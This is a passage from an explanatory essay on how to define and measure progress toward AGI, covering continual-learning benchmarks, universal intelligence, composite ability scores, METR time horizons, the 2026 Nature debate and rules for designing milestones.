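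One *AI 2027* author replied to Patel that developers could retrain a model on data from its work every week and eventually every day. He gave even odds of humanlike learning on the job by the end of 2028, largely because he expected AI to speed up AI research by then. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, saw no fundamental difference between human learning and reinforcement learning, since people also notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust. He thought models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but are improving at both. He also thought simple retraining would probably solve Patel's editing problems, and that lack of general competence usually holds models back more than an inability to learn on the job.

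Lampinen thinks notes, retrieval of past experience and regular retraining may together be enough for a model to improve with experience. The difficulties may be mostly practical, such as the expense of updating a model separately for each user. But he also thinks something more basic may have to change, because people have no sharp boundary between their current thoughts and what they have learned over the years.

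The experiments don't settle which of these is right. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares methods that change a model's prompt with methods that change its weights, and finds that changing the prompt alone is insufficient in most of the settings tested. Asawa and colleagues found that keeping the full history in the prompt worked best, but they tested no system that updates its weights. Together, these results suggest that long contexts produce some real learning, but that retraining will probably also be needed.

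### Speed of adaptation as a goal

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, want to replace AGI as the goal of AI research with what they call Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system would qualify if it could learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They propose measuring progress by how fast a system learns new skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues' definition resembles Chollet's, but they object to his use of the word "general" and to human performance as the standard for progress. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess only compared with other people, since ordinary computers beat him. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk reply that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that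 real people never have enough of these and can handle only a tiny share of possible tasks. Both claims can be true, and neither affects how to measure learning.

The larger problem is that speed alone doesn't measure what the paper's definition requires. Q at first gains skill six times as fast as P, but if a human expert scores 92, Q never outperforms the expert, while P does so in session 13. A usable test would have to set a target and record how much experience a system needs to reach it. The paper proposes no such test and deliberately leaves open which tasks count as useful.

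Its argument for specialisation is also hard to reconcile with its measure. The main example is AlphaFold, which became extremely good at predicting the shapes of proteins by specialising in that problem. AlphaFold can't learn other tasks, so it would score low on a test of adaptation. As with Chollet's chess program, the credit for its skill would go to the researchers who built it.

### Cost, experience and prior exposure

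Learning curves are expensive to measure. Calculating the normalised gain requires running every system on the tasks both with and without memory, and Asawa's team averaged five runs of each task to reduce noise. They kept their sequences to tens of problems partly because longer ones would cost more and be harder to validate. One run of Opus 5 on the Continual Learning Exam, with two attempts per level, cost $721 and took 59 hours. Patel's test is whether an AI video editor understands his channel after six months, and no benchmark here comes close to testing that.

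The tester must also decide what counts as a unit of experience. If each session takes P one hour and Q three, P is ahead at every point when scores are plotted against hours instead of sessions. By the time Q first scores 90, P has had at least 15 sessions and scores 98 or more. The choice of unit also changes the AlphaStar comparison. AlphaStar needed thousands of times more play than a person, but many copies played at once, so it learned faster in calendar time. Time is the more useful measure for someone with a deadline, while the amount of practice matters more in a field where each attempt is expensive or data is scarce.

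Prior exposure is harder to deal with. The obscure names in Asawa's database keep a model from recognising it, and the normalised gain subtracts whatever a model can do without memory. But a developer could still train a model on thousands of invented databases until it was very good at learning new ones. Its steep curve would then be a false pass, unless it also learned tasks like poker or radio mapping faster, which would mean it had become a better learner in general.

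Giving every model the same preparation, as in the train-before-test experiments, would reduce these advantages wherever outsiders can retrain the models. The Continual Learning Exam is especially vulnerable to such advantages because it uses real files. The Ibex design and its bug fixes are public, so a model may appear to learn during the exam what it had already learned in training. The exam also releases its data and suggests using it to train models to learn better. If a developer does so, its models' later scores on the exam will be much harder to interpret.

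## Combining many domains into one milestone

A chess program can't meet a milestone that also requires writing a letter, following a film and planning a journey. Researchers who distrust single benchmarks have therefore proposed testing many abilities at once. Whoever designs such a test must decide which abilities to include and how much each should count. Even a general learner may score low on all of them if it hasn't learned much yet.

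### Universal intelligence

The broadest proposal covers every task that a computer could set. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed psychologists' many definitions of intelligence into the statement that it "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. Guessing one head every time is best if the coins are fair, but an agent that notices a bias can do better.

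Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ includes every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments have a low K.

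Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only three environments, with invented complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/16 and 1/1,024. A specialised system that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001. A modest learner that earned half the reward in each of the two simpler environments and nothing in the complex one would score about 0.156, or 160 times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because that program can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

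The weights have to be unequal because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they consider a preference for simple explanations part of intelligence. For example, almost everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Simple environments aren't necessarily easy, and a very complicated environment could be easy if it gave the full reward whatever the agent did.

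Universal intelligence measures learning as well as skill, since an agent has to work out how each environment behaves by acting in it. Legg and Hutter criticise ordinary intelligence tests for measuring only what a person can already do, which could make a fast learner with little schooling look unintelligent. They also recognised that the length of a test can determine which system scores higher, as it did for systems P and Q in the learning-curve example. To avoid choosing a test length, they let each environment spread a limited total reward over time in its own way.

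Nobody can calculate universal intelligence or Chollet's measure, because both require finding the shortest program and no general method can do that. A tester could approximate universal intelligence by generating random programs, running the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a practical version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, but acknowledged that building a test from the formula is not straightforward.

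The choice of weights is a deeper problem. The weights depend on program length, which depends on the programming language, so changing the language can change which of two agents ranks higher. In 2007, Legg and Hutter expected this to matter little for highly intelligent machines as long as the language was simple, and described their measure as objective. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the measure is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the language.

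Even if everyone agreed on a language, very simple environments would dominate the score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. Practising law or medicine presumably takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so these domains would barely affect the score. So a test of every possible domain still depends on somebody's judgment about which domains matter.

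### Ten human abilities

More practical proposals cover only what people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of statistical studies of human test scores. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

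| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Fourati gives GPT-5 a total of 58, one point more than the sum of these scores. The scores are for the leading models of 2023 and 2025, and newer models may have a different profile.

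Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and let graders assess systems on them using the best tests available. They expect this approach to stay useful longer than a fixed set of questions, which a developer can prepare for. However, two graders may give the same system different scores.

Learning is tested mainly under long-term memory storage, which is worth 10 points. In the example tasks, a system must recall what it discussed with somebody yesterday, or format a balance sheet by a standard it learned earlier in the week. The reasoning section gives one more point for working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on each attempt. GPT-5 earned none of these 11 points. A system that stored no new memories could still score 90 if it did everything else perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this, compare such a system to a person with amnesia, and recommend publishing the ten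 scores alongside the total.

They also warn that developers can hide a weakness by relying on a strength, which they call a "capability contortion". For example, a model that can't store memories may keep a whole project in its prompt. They consider this expensive and expect it to fail on work that requires weeks of accumulated context. The Continual Learning Bench results partly support this view, because models that kept their full history improved, but far less than the tasks allowed.

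### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, also lists ten abilities, which it calls faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

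The framework treats learning and memory as separate faculties, so it counts being unable to update remembered facts as a learning problem and losing a learned fact as a memory problem. Learning includes forming concepts, improving through practice, copying others, responding to rewards and picking up new languages. Memory includes forgetting outdated information. Burnell and colleagues admit that the two faculties may be hard to test separately.

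They propose testing each faculty with several kinds of private task, which an independent party would check. A representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education would do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show what percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each faculty. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they don't add the ten results together.

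Their paper profiles only hypothetical systems, because many of the necessary tests didn't exist. DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties in the framework where Burnell and colleagues saw the largest gaps in existing tests: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

Comparing systems with people gives the scores a clear meaning. Burnell and colleagues write that a system below the human median in even one faculty shows significant weaknesses, but most people would fail that test too. If scores in the ten faculties followed a bell curve and correlated at 0.5, about as strongly as people's scores on different cognitive tests usually do, only about one person in 11 would be above the median in all ten. A system could therefore fall short in one or two faculties and still have a more even profile than many adults. How far it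 falls short matters more than whether it does, because a person slightly below the median in memory can still hold a job, while one who remembers nothing from yesterday probably can't.

The two frameworks could also disagree about the same product. Hendrycks and colleagues treat long prompts and external search as substitutes that mask poor memory. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind consider only what a system can do, and want to test it with its built-in tools. A model with an excellent notepad tool might therefore pass DeepMind's memory tests but get little credit for memory from Hendrycks and colleagues. DeepMind's approach better predicts how the product will perform, but makes it harder to tell what the model contributes. For example, a system that looks up a historical date hasn't shown that the model remembers it. Burnell and colleagues do at least recommend giving the human participants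 the same tools.

### Averages and weak points

A milestone usually needs a single pass mark, so somebody has to combine the scores. The ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. The geometric mean, which multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, mostly doesn't. These invented systems show how much the choice matters:

| Scores in ten domains | Average | Geometric mean |
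|---|---|---|
| 100 in six domains, 0 in four | 60 | 0 |
| 100 in six domains, 10 in four | 64 | 40 |
| 55 in all ten | 55 | 55 |

The uneven system with four zeros has a higher ordinary average than the even one, but its geometric mean is zero, which implies that it has no general ability. A company that wants to automate work in the six strong domains would reasonably prefer the uneven system, but someone who wants to know whether a system could cope with any job would prefer the even one, since most jobs draw on several abilities at once.

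Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises the equal weights that Hendrycks and colleagues use. Under these weights, a system that scores 90% on processing speed and 0% on memory storage gets nine points for speed and loses only ten for being unable to retain anything. If memory storage counted for half the total instead of a tenth, GPT-5's score would fall from 57 to about 32. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable, but nobody has evidence that would settle which are right.

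The geometric mean has the opposite fault, because it is extremely sensitive to scores near zero. With the scores in the table of ten abilities, GPT-5's geometric mean is 0. If its memory score rose from 0% to 1%, the mean would jump to 39%, although no grader could reliably detect such a small improvement. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 after replacing the zero with a tiny positive number.

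Fourati proposes a compromise that averages the results of a series of means, ranging from the ordinary average to one that penalizes low scores even more than the geometric mean does. On this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. In support, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%. This is weak evidence, since percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by chance. The best ARC-AGI-2 score has since risen to about 90%, but that doesn't mean AI is 90% coherent.

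### Why a score is not a fraction of the way

GPT-5's score of 57 out of 100 would mean it is 57% of the way to AGI only if each point represented about the same amount of progress, and nothing in the method ensures this. GPT-4 scored two points below GPT-5 in English usage, while the ten points for storing memories may require a new kind of system. Extrapolating from 27 points in 2023 and 57 in 2025 to a date for 100 treats all points as equally hard to get.

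The problem affects any test whose designers choose the mix of tasks. Suppose a system learns one of three skills each year, and two tests differ in how many questions they have on each skill.

| Year | Skill acquired | Score if the skills have 10, 30 and 60 questions | Score if they have 60, 30 and 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 10 | 60 |
| 2 | B | 40 | 90 |
| 3 | C | 100 | 100 |

The same system's progress sped up on one test and slowed down on the other, although its score rose every year on both. Such scores can be used to rank systems or to show that one has reached a stated level, but not to measure how far it still has to go. Epoch's index has the same limitation, and adding more domains doesn't remove it, because somebody still chooses how many questions each domain gets.

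### Measures by length of task

One way around this problem is to use a unit that exists outside the test, such as time. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), Richard Ngo proposed the term "t-AGI" for a system that outperforms most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time t for each task. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at tasks such as answering questions about a short passage, and a one-month AGI at tasks such as writing a large piece of software. Like a composite test, this definition covers many domains, but it sets a series of milestones instead of one.

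It also tests learning without a separate test, as long as the long tasks require learning. An expert with a minute has to rely on existing skills, but one with a month can learn a new field while doing the task. A system that couldn't learn on the job would probably fall behind as t increased, even if it beat everyone at short tasks.

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure models by task length. METR pays programmers to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A three-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for three hours or reliably succeeds at tasks of that length.

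Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports METR's estimates as four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures with which to estimate an upper limit. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed an estimate of 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. METR corrected its statistical model in March, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20% and may explain why Becker's figure of 14.5 hours is higher than the published 12.

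In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the figure is only a lower bound. The rate of progress is also uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that time horizons doubled every 89 days after the start of 2024, compared with about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

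Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs for a month to do it. Lee also points out that METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check. In a real workplace, goals change, other people get involved, and colleagues may disagree about whether the work was good.

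Opus 4.6 is not a 12-hour AGI in Ngo's sense, because his definition requires a system to outperform most experts on most cognitive tasks. METR instead measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, that a model completes half the time. This time horizon is a domain benchmark with an unusually meaningful scale. The scale still has limits, because an eight-hour task made of a hundred routine five-minute steps may be much easier for a machine than one that takes a person eight hours of thought. A model's horizon could also be long in programming, where developers have concentrated their training, and short in planning a building or managing a dispute.

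### The dispute in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026) that AI's broad performance had already reached the level of AGI. They wrote that people are "no longer alone in the space of general intelligence", according to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Two of the four authors are philosophers, and the others work in computer science and linguistics.

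They argue that critics hold machines to standards that people don't meet. No person is perfect or an expert in everything, and general intelligence doesn't have to exceed human ability. They also think many features of human thought are inessential to it. Instead of relying on one decisive test, they consider increasingly demanding kinds of evidence, as people do when they judge each other. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes three levels:

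- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues judge that the leading language models meet the Turing-test and expert levels. They don't consider the superhuman level necessary, since few people reach it. Salvaggio (2026) writes in a critical response, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, that their argument depends on functionalism, the view that what matters about a mind is what it does.

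In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expand on their short reply in *Nature*. They say that Chen and colleagues have weakened the meaning of AGI, which used to require flexible and reliable performance in unfamiliar situations. They argue that success on many benchmarks doesn't show such performance, because developers can train for the tests and small changes to a task can then cause failures. They add that AI has had modest economic effects so far and that language models still depend on people to set tasks and correct mistakes.

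They also argue that correct answers can come from the wrong kind of process. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs that had people in them. The pigeons could do this with new photographs too, but nobody concluded that they could reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did, but when the evidence was thin, the models gave confident answers while people tended to withhold judgment.

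Quattrociocchi and colleagues are more convincing about unfamiliar situations than about inner processes. They cite Legg and Hutter's definition, which does require success in a wide range of environments. But Legg and Hutter also wrote that they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside, as long as it performs well. The news study is more persuasive as evidence about behaviour, since overconfidence will cause mistakes that a test of final ratings doesn't detect. The economic evidence is weak because companies can take years to adopt a useful technology and, as Hendrycks and colleagues note, a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions.

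Chen and colleagues are right that a fair standard can't demand more of machines than of people. Their argument is weaker where it relies on olympiad medals and doctoral-level problems, which mostly show present skill. Wang and Chollet consider such skill good evidence that a person can learn, but not that a program can. The two sides could agree on every benchmark score and still disagree about AGI, because Chen and colleagues consider broad skill sufficient, while Wang and Chollet also require a system to adapt. Results on unfamiliar tasks and direct tests of learning could settle the disagreement, but more benchmarks of the same kind wouldn't.

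### Early learners on a broad test

Broad tests make false passes less likely, though by how much depends on how developers prepare. If a specialised system had an independent, even chance of passing each of ten tests, it would pass all ten about once in a thousand attempts. In practice, a developer who prepares for one published test usually prepares for the others. A collection of specialised programs, which was a concern in the 2012 AGI roadmap, could still pass, but it would cost far more to build than a chess program.

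Testing across many domains also helps a general learner somewhat. In the worked example of a learner and a specialised system, the learner matched the specialist's average across all ten domains long before it caught up in the specialist's own field. The learner fares worse against a broad rival. If the rival were a finished system that scored 50 in every domain and never improved, the learner would have the lower average for its first 75 hours, even though it would later approach 95. A single broad test during those hours would rank the finished system higher, which would mislead anyone interested in how the two will eventually compare.

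A strict way of combining scores makes this error worse. The geometric mean protects against false passes by giving an overall score of 0 to any system that scores 0 in one ability, but a half-built general system may also score 0 in one ability. If it scored 100 in the other nine, it would still get the same overall score as a system that could do nothing.

Including learning among the abilities partly solves this problem. A system that scored 100 for learning and 0 for the other nine faculties would average 10, which looks like failure, but its full profile would show its remarkable ability to learn. However, an untrained learner might not score 100, because it would first have to understand the instructions. Legg and Hutter avoided this difficulty by guiding agents with rewards, as trainers do with animals, so that a system needs no language to take the test. The practical composites compare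 machines with educated adults, and many of their tasks require an education that an early learner hasn't had.

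## How to design a milestone and read its result

Whoever sets a milestone has to decide how much a pass or a failure should change people's minds.

### The likelihood ratio

A pass is evidence of general progress only if a system is more likely to pass with general progress than without it. The strength of that evidence is the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = chance of a pass given general progress / chance of a pass given only narrow progress

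Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system represents general progress. The table shows how two tests, with invented pass rates, would change that estimate.

| | Undemanding test | Demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a pass given general progress | 60% | 30% |
| Chance of a pass given only narrow progress | 50% | 3% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 1.2 | 10 |
| Estimate after a pass | 23% | 71% |
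| Estimate after a failure | 17% | 15% |

We can check the figures for the demanding test with 100 hypothetical new systems, 20 of which represent general progress. On average, 6 of those 20 pass, and so do 2.4 of the other 80. Systems that represent general progress therefore make up 71% of the passes (6 of 8.4) and 15% of the failures (14 of 91.6).

Passing the demanding test is strong evidence of general abilities, but failing it is only weak evidence against them, because nearly every system fails, including most that have general abilities.

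Nobody knows the real pass rates in advance, and people who disagree about a milestone often disagree about how likely a narrow system is to pass it. Hofstadter, for example, thought a narrow system was likely to pass the Winograd challenge because he expected brute-force techniques to solve it.

The number of systems that try also matters. If 50 narrow systems each have an independent 3% chance of passing, the chance that at least one does is 78%. The news that some AI has passed for the first time then has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.3 in favor of general progress. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that any developer had made general progress should raise that to no more than 24%.

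### Newman's criteria

Steve Newman, who writes about AI progress, proposed four criteria for milestones when GPT-4 was one of the leading models:

- The milestone is clearly defined and easy to evaluate.
- It relates to something important, such as a crucial capability or an effect on the economy.
- It measures what people actually want to know, not a proxy that goes along with it in humans but might not in machines.
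- It has no degenerate solutions, which meet the wording of the milestone but defeat its purpose.

Newman thinks the features that make proxies attractive also make them misleading. A chessboard or an exam booklet contains all the relevant information, which makes success easy to score but also lets a system succeed with methods that would fail in a messier setting. He points out that people often expected AI to take longer to master artificial tasks than it did, but expected self-driving cars too soon. He doesn't think this is a coincidence, though a single real-world task isn't much evidence.

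One example of a degenerate solution is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 120-page book of mostly nonsensical prose and poetry by a program called Racter, published in 1984. A milestone for the first published book by an AI would therefore have been met decades before any program could write a decent story. Similarly, a program could get a contribution accepted by an open-source software project just by correcting spelling mistakes.

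Newman also warned against counting milestones. A robot that has mastered skiing, tennis, gymnastics and swimming may still be far from mastering every Olympic sport, because it hasn't yet played on a team or wrestled an opponent. He therefore wanted milestones that require abilities models lacked at the time, such as long-term memory, repeated exploration and revision, creative insight, and robust reasoning.

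### How his proposals have fared

One of Newman's favourite proposals was to have an AI try to resolve a random sample of open tickets (bug reports and feature requests) from public software projects. The AI would reach the milestone if the projects' maintainers accepted a stated share of its fixes.

He saw a problem with this. Once AI could handle a certain kind of ticket, people would use it to clear those tickets, leaving only the ones it couldn't handle. The score might then stay flat or fall while AI improved. Testers could freeze the list of tickets, but the solutions might end up in training data, and the testers would need another way to judge the fixes.

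SWE-bench Verified uses a fixed list of tasks and judges solutions by automatic tests instead of maintainers' review. OpenAI found that solutions had leaked and that some tests were faulty. *AI Benchmarks*, a summary of the AI Index 2026, reports that scores rose from 60% to nearly 100% in one year. The higher figure is well above the best score OpenAI reported in February 2026, and OpenAI's audit suggests that a model could hardly reach it without prior knowledge of the solutions or tests.

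Newman also suggested measuring what share of jobs on freelance marketplaces an AI could complete. The Remote Labor Index now does something similar by having human graders compare an AI's work on real freelance projects with a person's. Andon Café goes further by having an AI agent own and run a real café. An AI can't easily do well at either through a trick that works only on exams, but a single café is a case study and can't support a precise score.

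His milestone for new mathematical theorems has fared best. He would have counted one publishable result as modest evidence of creativity and insight, and a growing number across various fields as stronger evidence. He excluded results from specialised systems and results that people published only because an AI had produced them. According to Zvi's *AI #189*, OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics in October 2026, using an average of three hours of computation per problem. Luck is unlikely to explain that many solutions. But they are all in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, so they are weaker evidence of creativity in fields without such checks.

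### Five design rules

The failures of earlier benchmarks suggest five rules for designing a milestone. All of them have costs.

The first rule is to keep the domains hidden until the test, because developers who know them can prepare a specialised system. For its test of learning through repeated play, Epoch AI wanted a fairly obscure game that models were unlikely to have learned in training. Hidden tests are expensive, though, because each use may reveal the domain and force the testers to create a new test. Outsiders also can't check whether the questions are fair. In a post about the decline of classic benchmarks, Epoch AI says short, easily graded text questions no longer work well, and the alternatives take more time and money to create.

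The second rule is to state what prior knowledge, experience, memory and tools the system may have. A milestone of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 that didn't specify the memory arrangement would have given no clear result for GPT-6 Astra, because ARC Prize published two scores for it, one that met the milestone and one that didn't. Limits on prior knowledge are hard to enforce because developers rarely disclose all their training data. Testers can partly get around this by testing the system before giving it any material.

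The third rule is to test several times, at points fixed in advance, since a single early score can miss a system that learns quickly. Repeated testing costs several times as much, and the system may improve only because it has become used to the format. The result also depends on how much room there is to improve. Epoch wanted a game that systems would start out playing badly, but models were already fairly good at the one it chose, and they have shown little or no improvement over repeated games.

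The fourth rule is to use several unrelated domains. Suppose a system with general abilities has a 70% chance of passing in any one domain and a narrow system has a 10% chance. Assume also that results in different domains are independent and that the estimate before the test is again 20%. Three possible pass marks then compare as follows.

| Pass mark | General system passes | Narrow system passes | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
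|---|---|---|---|---|
| One domain tested | 70% | 10% | 64% | 8% |
| All three domains | 34% | 0.1% | 99% | 14% |
| Two of three domains | 78% | 2.8% | 88% | 5% |

Requiring success in all three domains makes a pass very convincing but a failure less informative. Whether the system passes or fails, requiring two of three gives better evidence than testing one domain. But three tests provide no more evidence than one if the domains are so similar that a system that passes in one will pass in all of them.

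It is hard to tell how similar two domains are. Pereyda and Holder (2021), in *Measuring the Complexity of Domains Used to Evaluate AI Systems*, argue that comparing systems across domains requires measures of both complexity and similarity. They propose a measure of complexity based on how large a system has to be to reach each possible score. To approximate it, they trained neural networks of many sizes on four sets of images and a pole-balancing task. As they expected, pole-balancing came out as the easiest and a set of images with 100 categories as the hardest. But they had turned pole-balancing into an image-labelling task too, so the experiment gives little guidance on comparing domains as different as law and cooking. It also measured difficulty rather than similarity, and two equally difficult domains may require the same skill.

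The last rule is to write down beforehand what a pass and a failure would mean. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, a later essay by Newman, does this for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI has had no earth-shaking impact by 2035. In the fast one, AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity could arrive in about four years. His indicators included reliable AI agents and progress on tasks without clear right answers. In the fast scenario, he expected major progress on many of the indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. He also said that slow adoption because of regulation or inertia shouldn't count against the fast scenario.

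Even criteria written in advance can leave room for argument. Newman mentioned "unambiguously superhuman scores" on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam as possible signs of the fast scenario. AGI Society gives Astra's scores as 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. Whether 57.2% is superhuman depends on whether the comparison is with one expert or with a team of experts from every subject. A numerical pass mark avoids this problem. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight would be strong evidence of generality. However, people who commit to a criterion may be stuck with a bad one.

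### Rewriting a language milestone

The milestone "reaches human level on a language-understanding test" breaks most of these rules. It doesn't specify which test, which humans or how much preparation the system may have, and GLUE showed that passing such a test might mean little. A better milestone would measure how well a system learns a language it has never encountered.

The Machine Translation from One Book (MTOB) benchmark already does something like this. A model has to translate between English and Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web, using a grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of translated sentences (*Cartridges*, 2025). Kalamang is no longer a safe choice for a new milestone, because newer models may have trained on the benchmark. *SIEVE* (2026) leaves out sample questions to avoid leaking more of the benchmark.

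The rewritten milestone could work like this:

- Testers choose a little-documented language, a language that linguists have invented for the test, and an invented notation for recording dance steps. They keep all three secret.
- For each one, the system receives a rulebook, a word list and 375 translated examples. It can take notes but has no access to the web, and its developer declares the harness in advance.
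- The system translates new passages before it sees the material, after it has had a third of it, and after it has had all of it. If it does well before seeing any material, the testers replace that language or notation.
- Twenty adults study the same material for 40 hours. The system succeeds if its final score at least matches their median, and it passes the milestone if it succeeds with two of the three.

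The testers would also write down what each result would mean. A pass would be good evidence that the system can learn an unfamiliar set of symbols and rules from written instructions, but not that it can learn to repair a car or improve at a job over several months. If the system failed while its scores were still rising, the failure would be little evidence about its potential. If its scores barely moved after it had all the material, the failure would be better evidence that it can't learn this way.

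A developer could still game this milestone by training a model on thousands of invented languages and their grammars. If a general system had a 40% chance of passing and a narrow one had 5%, a pass would raise the estimated probability that a system is general from 20% to 67%. If the special training raised the narrow system's chance to 30%, a pass would raise the estimate only to 25%. Replacing the dance notation with an unfamiliar board game would help, since training on invented languages probably wouldn't prepare a model for it, but the game would need a different scoring method.

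A system could also copy patterns from the translated examples without using the rulebook. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar* (2024) reports one Kalamang translation in which the examples helped a model get the grammar right more than the book's explanations did. To detect copying, the testers could include rules that none of the examples illustrate. For instance, the rulebook might say that verbs take a special ending when the speaker only heard about an event. A system would then need the rulebook to translate "They say the river rose". The testers should report its score on such sentences separately.

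Grading is also difficult. No Kalamang speaker took part in that research, so the researchers couldn't judge translations into Kalamang. Automatic scoring can be unfair too. Where a Kalamang pronoun didn't show gender, a model wrote "He/She" and lost marks because the reference translation used something else. The milestone would therefore need graders who know each language well, and they are easiest to find for the invented languages.

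### Choosing a milestone for a purpose

Some people use milestones to study things other than generality. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) covers AI's economic effects and what drives its abilities. These five questions from the article need very different tests.

| Question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Can AI do a whole job? | Real, open-ended work, such as running a café |
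| Is AI improving in areas that matter, such as cybersecurity? | Skill in that domain |
| Can AI learn on the fly? | Scores over repeated attempts, as in Epoch's board-game test |
| Does training carry over to unfamiliar tasks? | Tasks far from the training data, such as puzzles from an undisclosed game |
| Can AI come up with new ideas? | Unsolved problems that probably require new ideas |

If a government wants to know whether an AI system can break into power stations, a domain benchmark of hacking skill is the right test. A specialised system that does well on it is not a false pass, because it doesn't matter whether the skill came from general intelligence or a billion practice attacks. Domain benchmarks are also the right way to test whether a system is useful for a particular job. A hospital that buys a program to read X-rays needs to know how accurate it is, not whether it could learn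 unrelated tasks.

Leaked answers and faulty questions are still a problem for such a test, because they misrepresent the skill itself. Epoch AI also points out that a test before release can't set an upper limit on what a system can do if the system improves through repeated attempts. Someone worried about a dangerous skill should therefore test it directly and check how quickly it improves with practice.

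To test for new ideas, Epoch selects unsolved mathematics problems that have a reasonable chance of requiring one. It treats an AI's solution only as a reason to look more closely at how the AI found it. This is a sensible way to interpret a rare result on almost any milestone, because an investigation can reveal whether the method would work elsewhere.

### The Metaculus question

Since January 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus has asked when the first "weakly general" AI system will appear. The original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, requires a single system to do four things:

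- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for programs that convince judges they are human.
- Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge.
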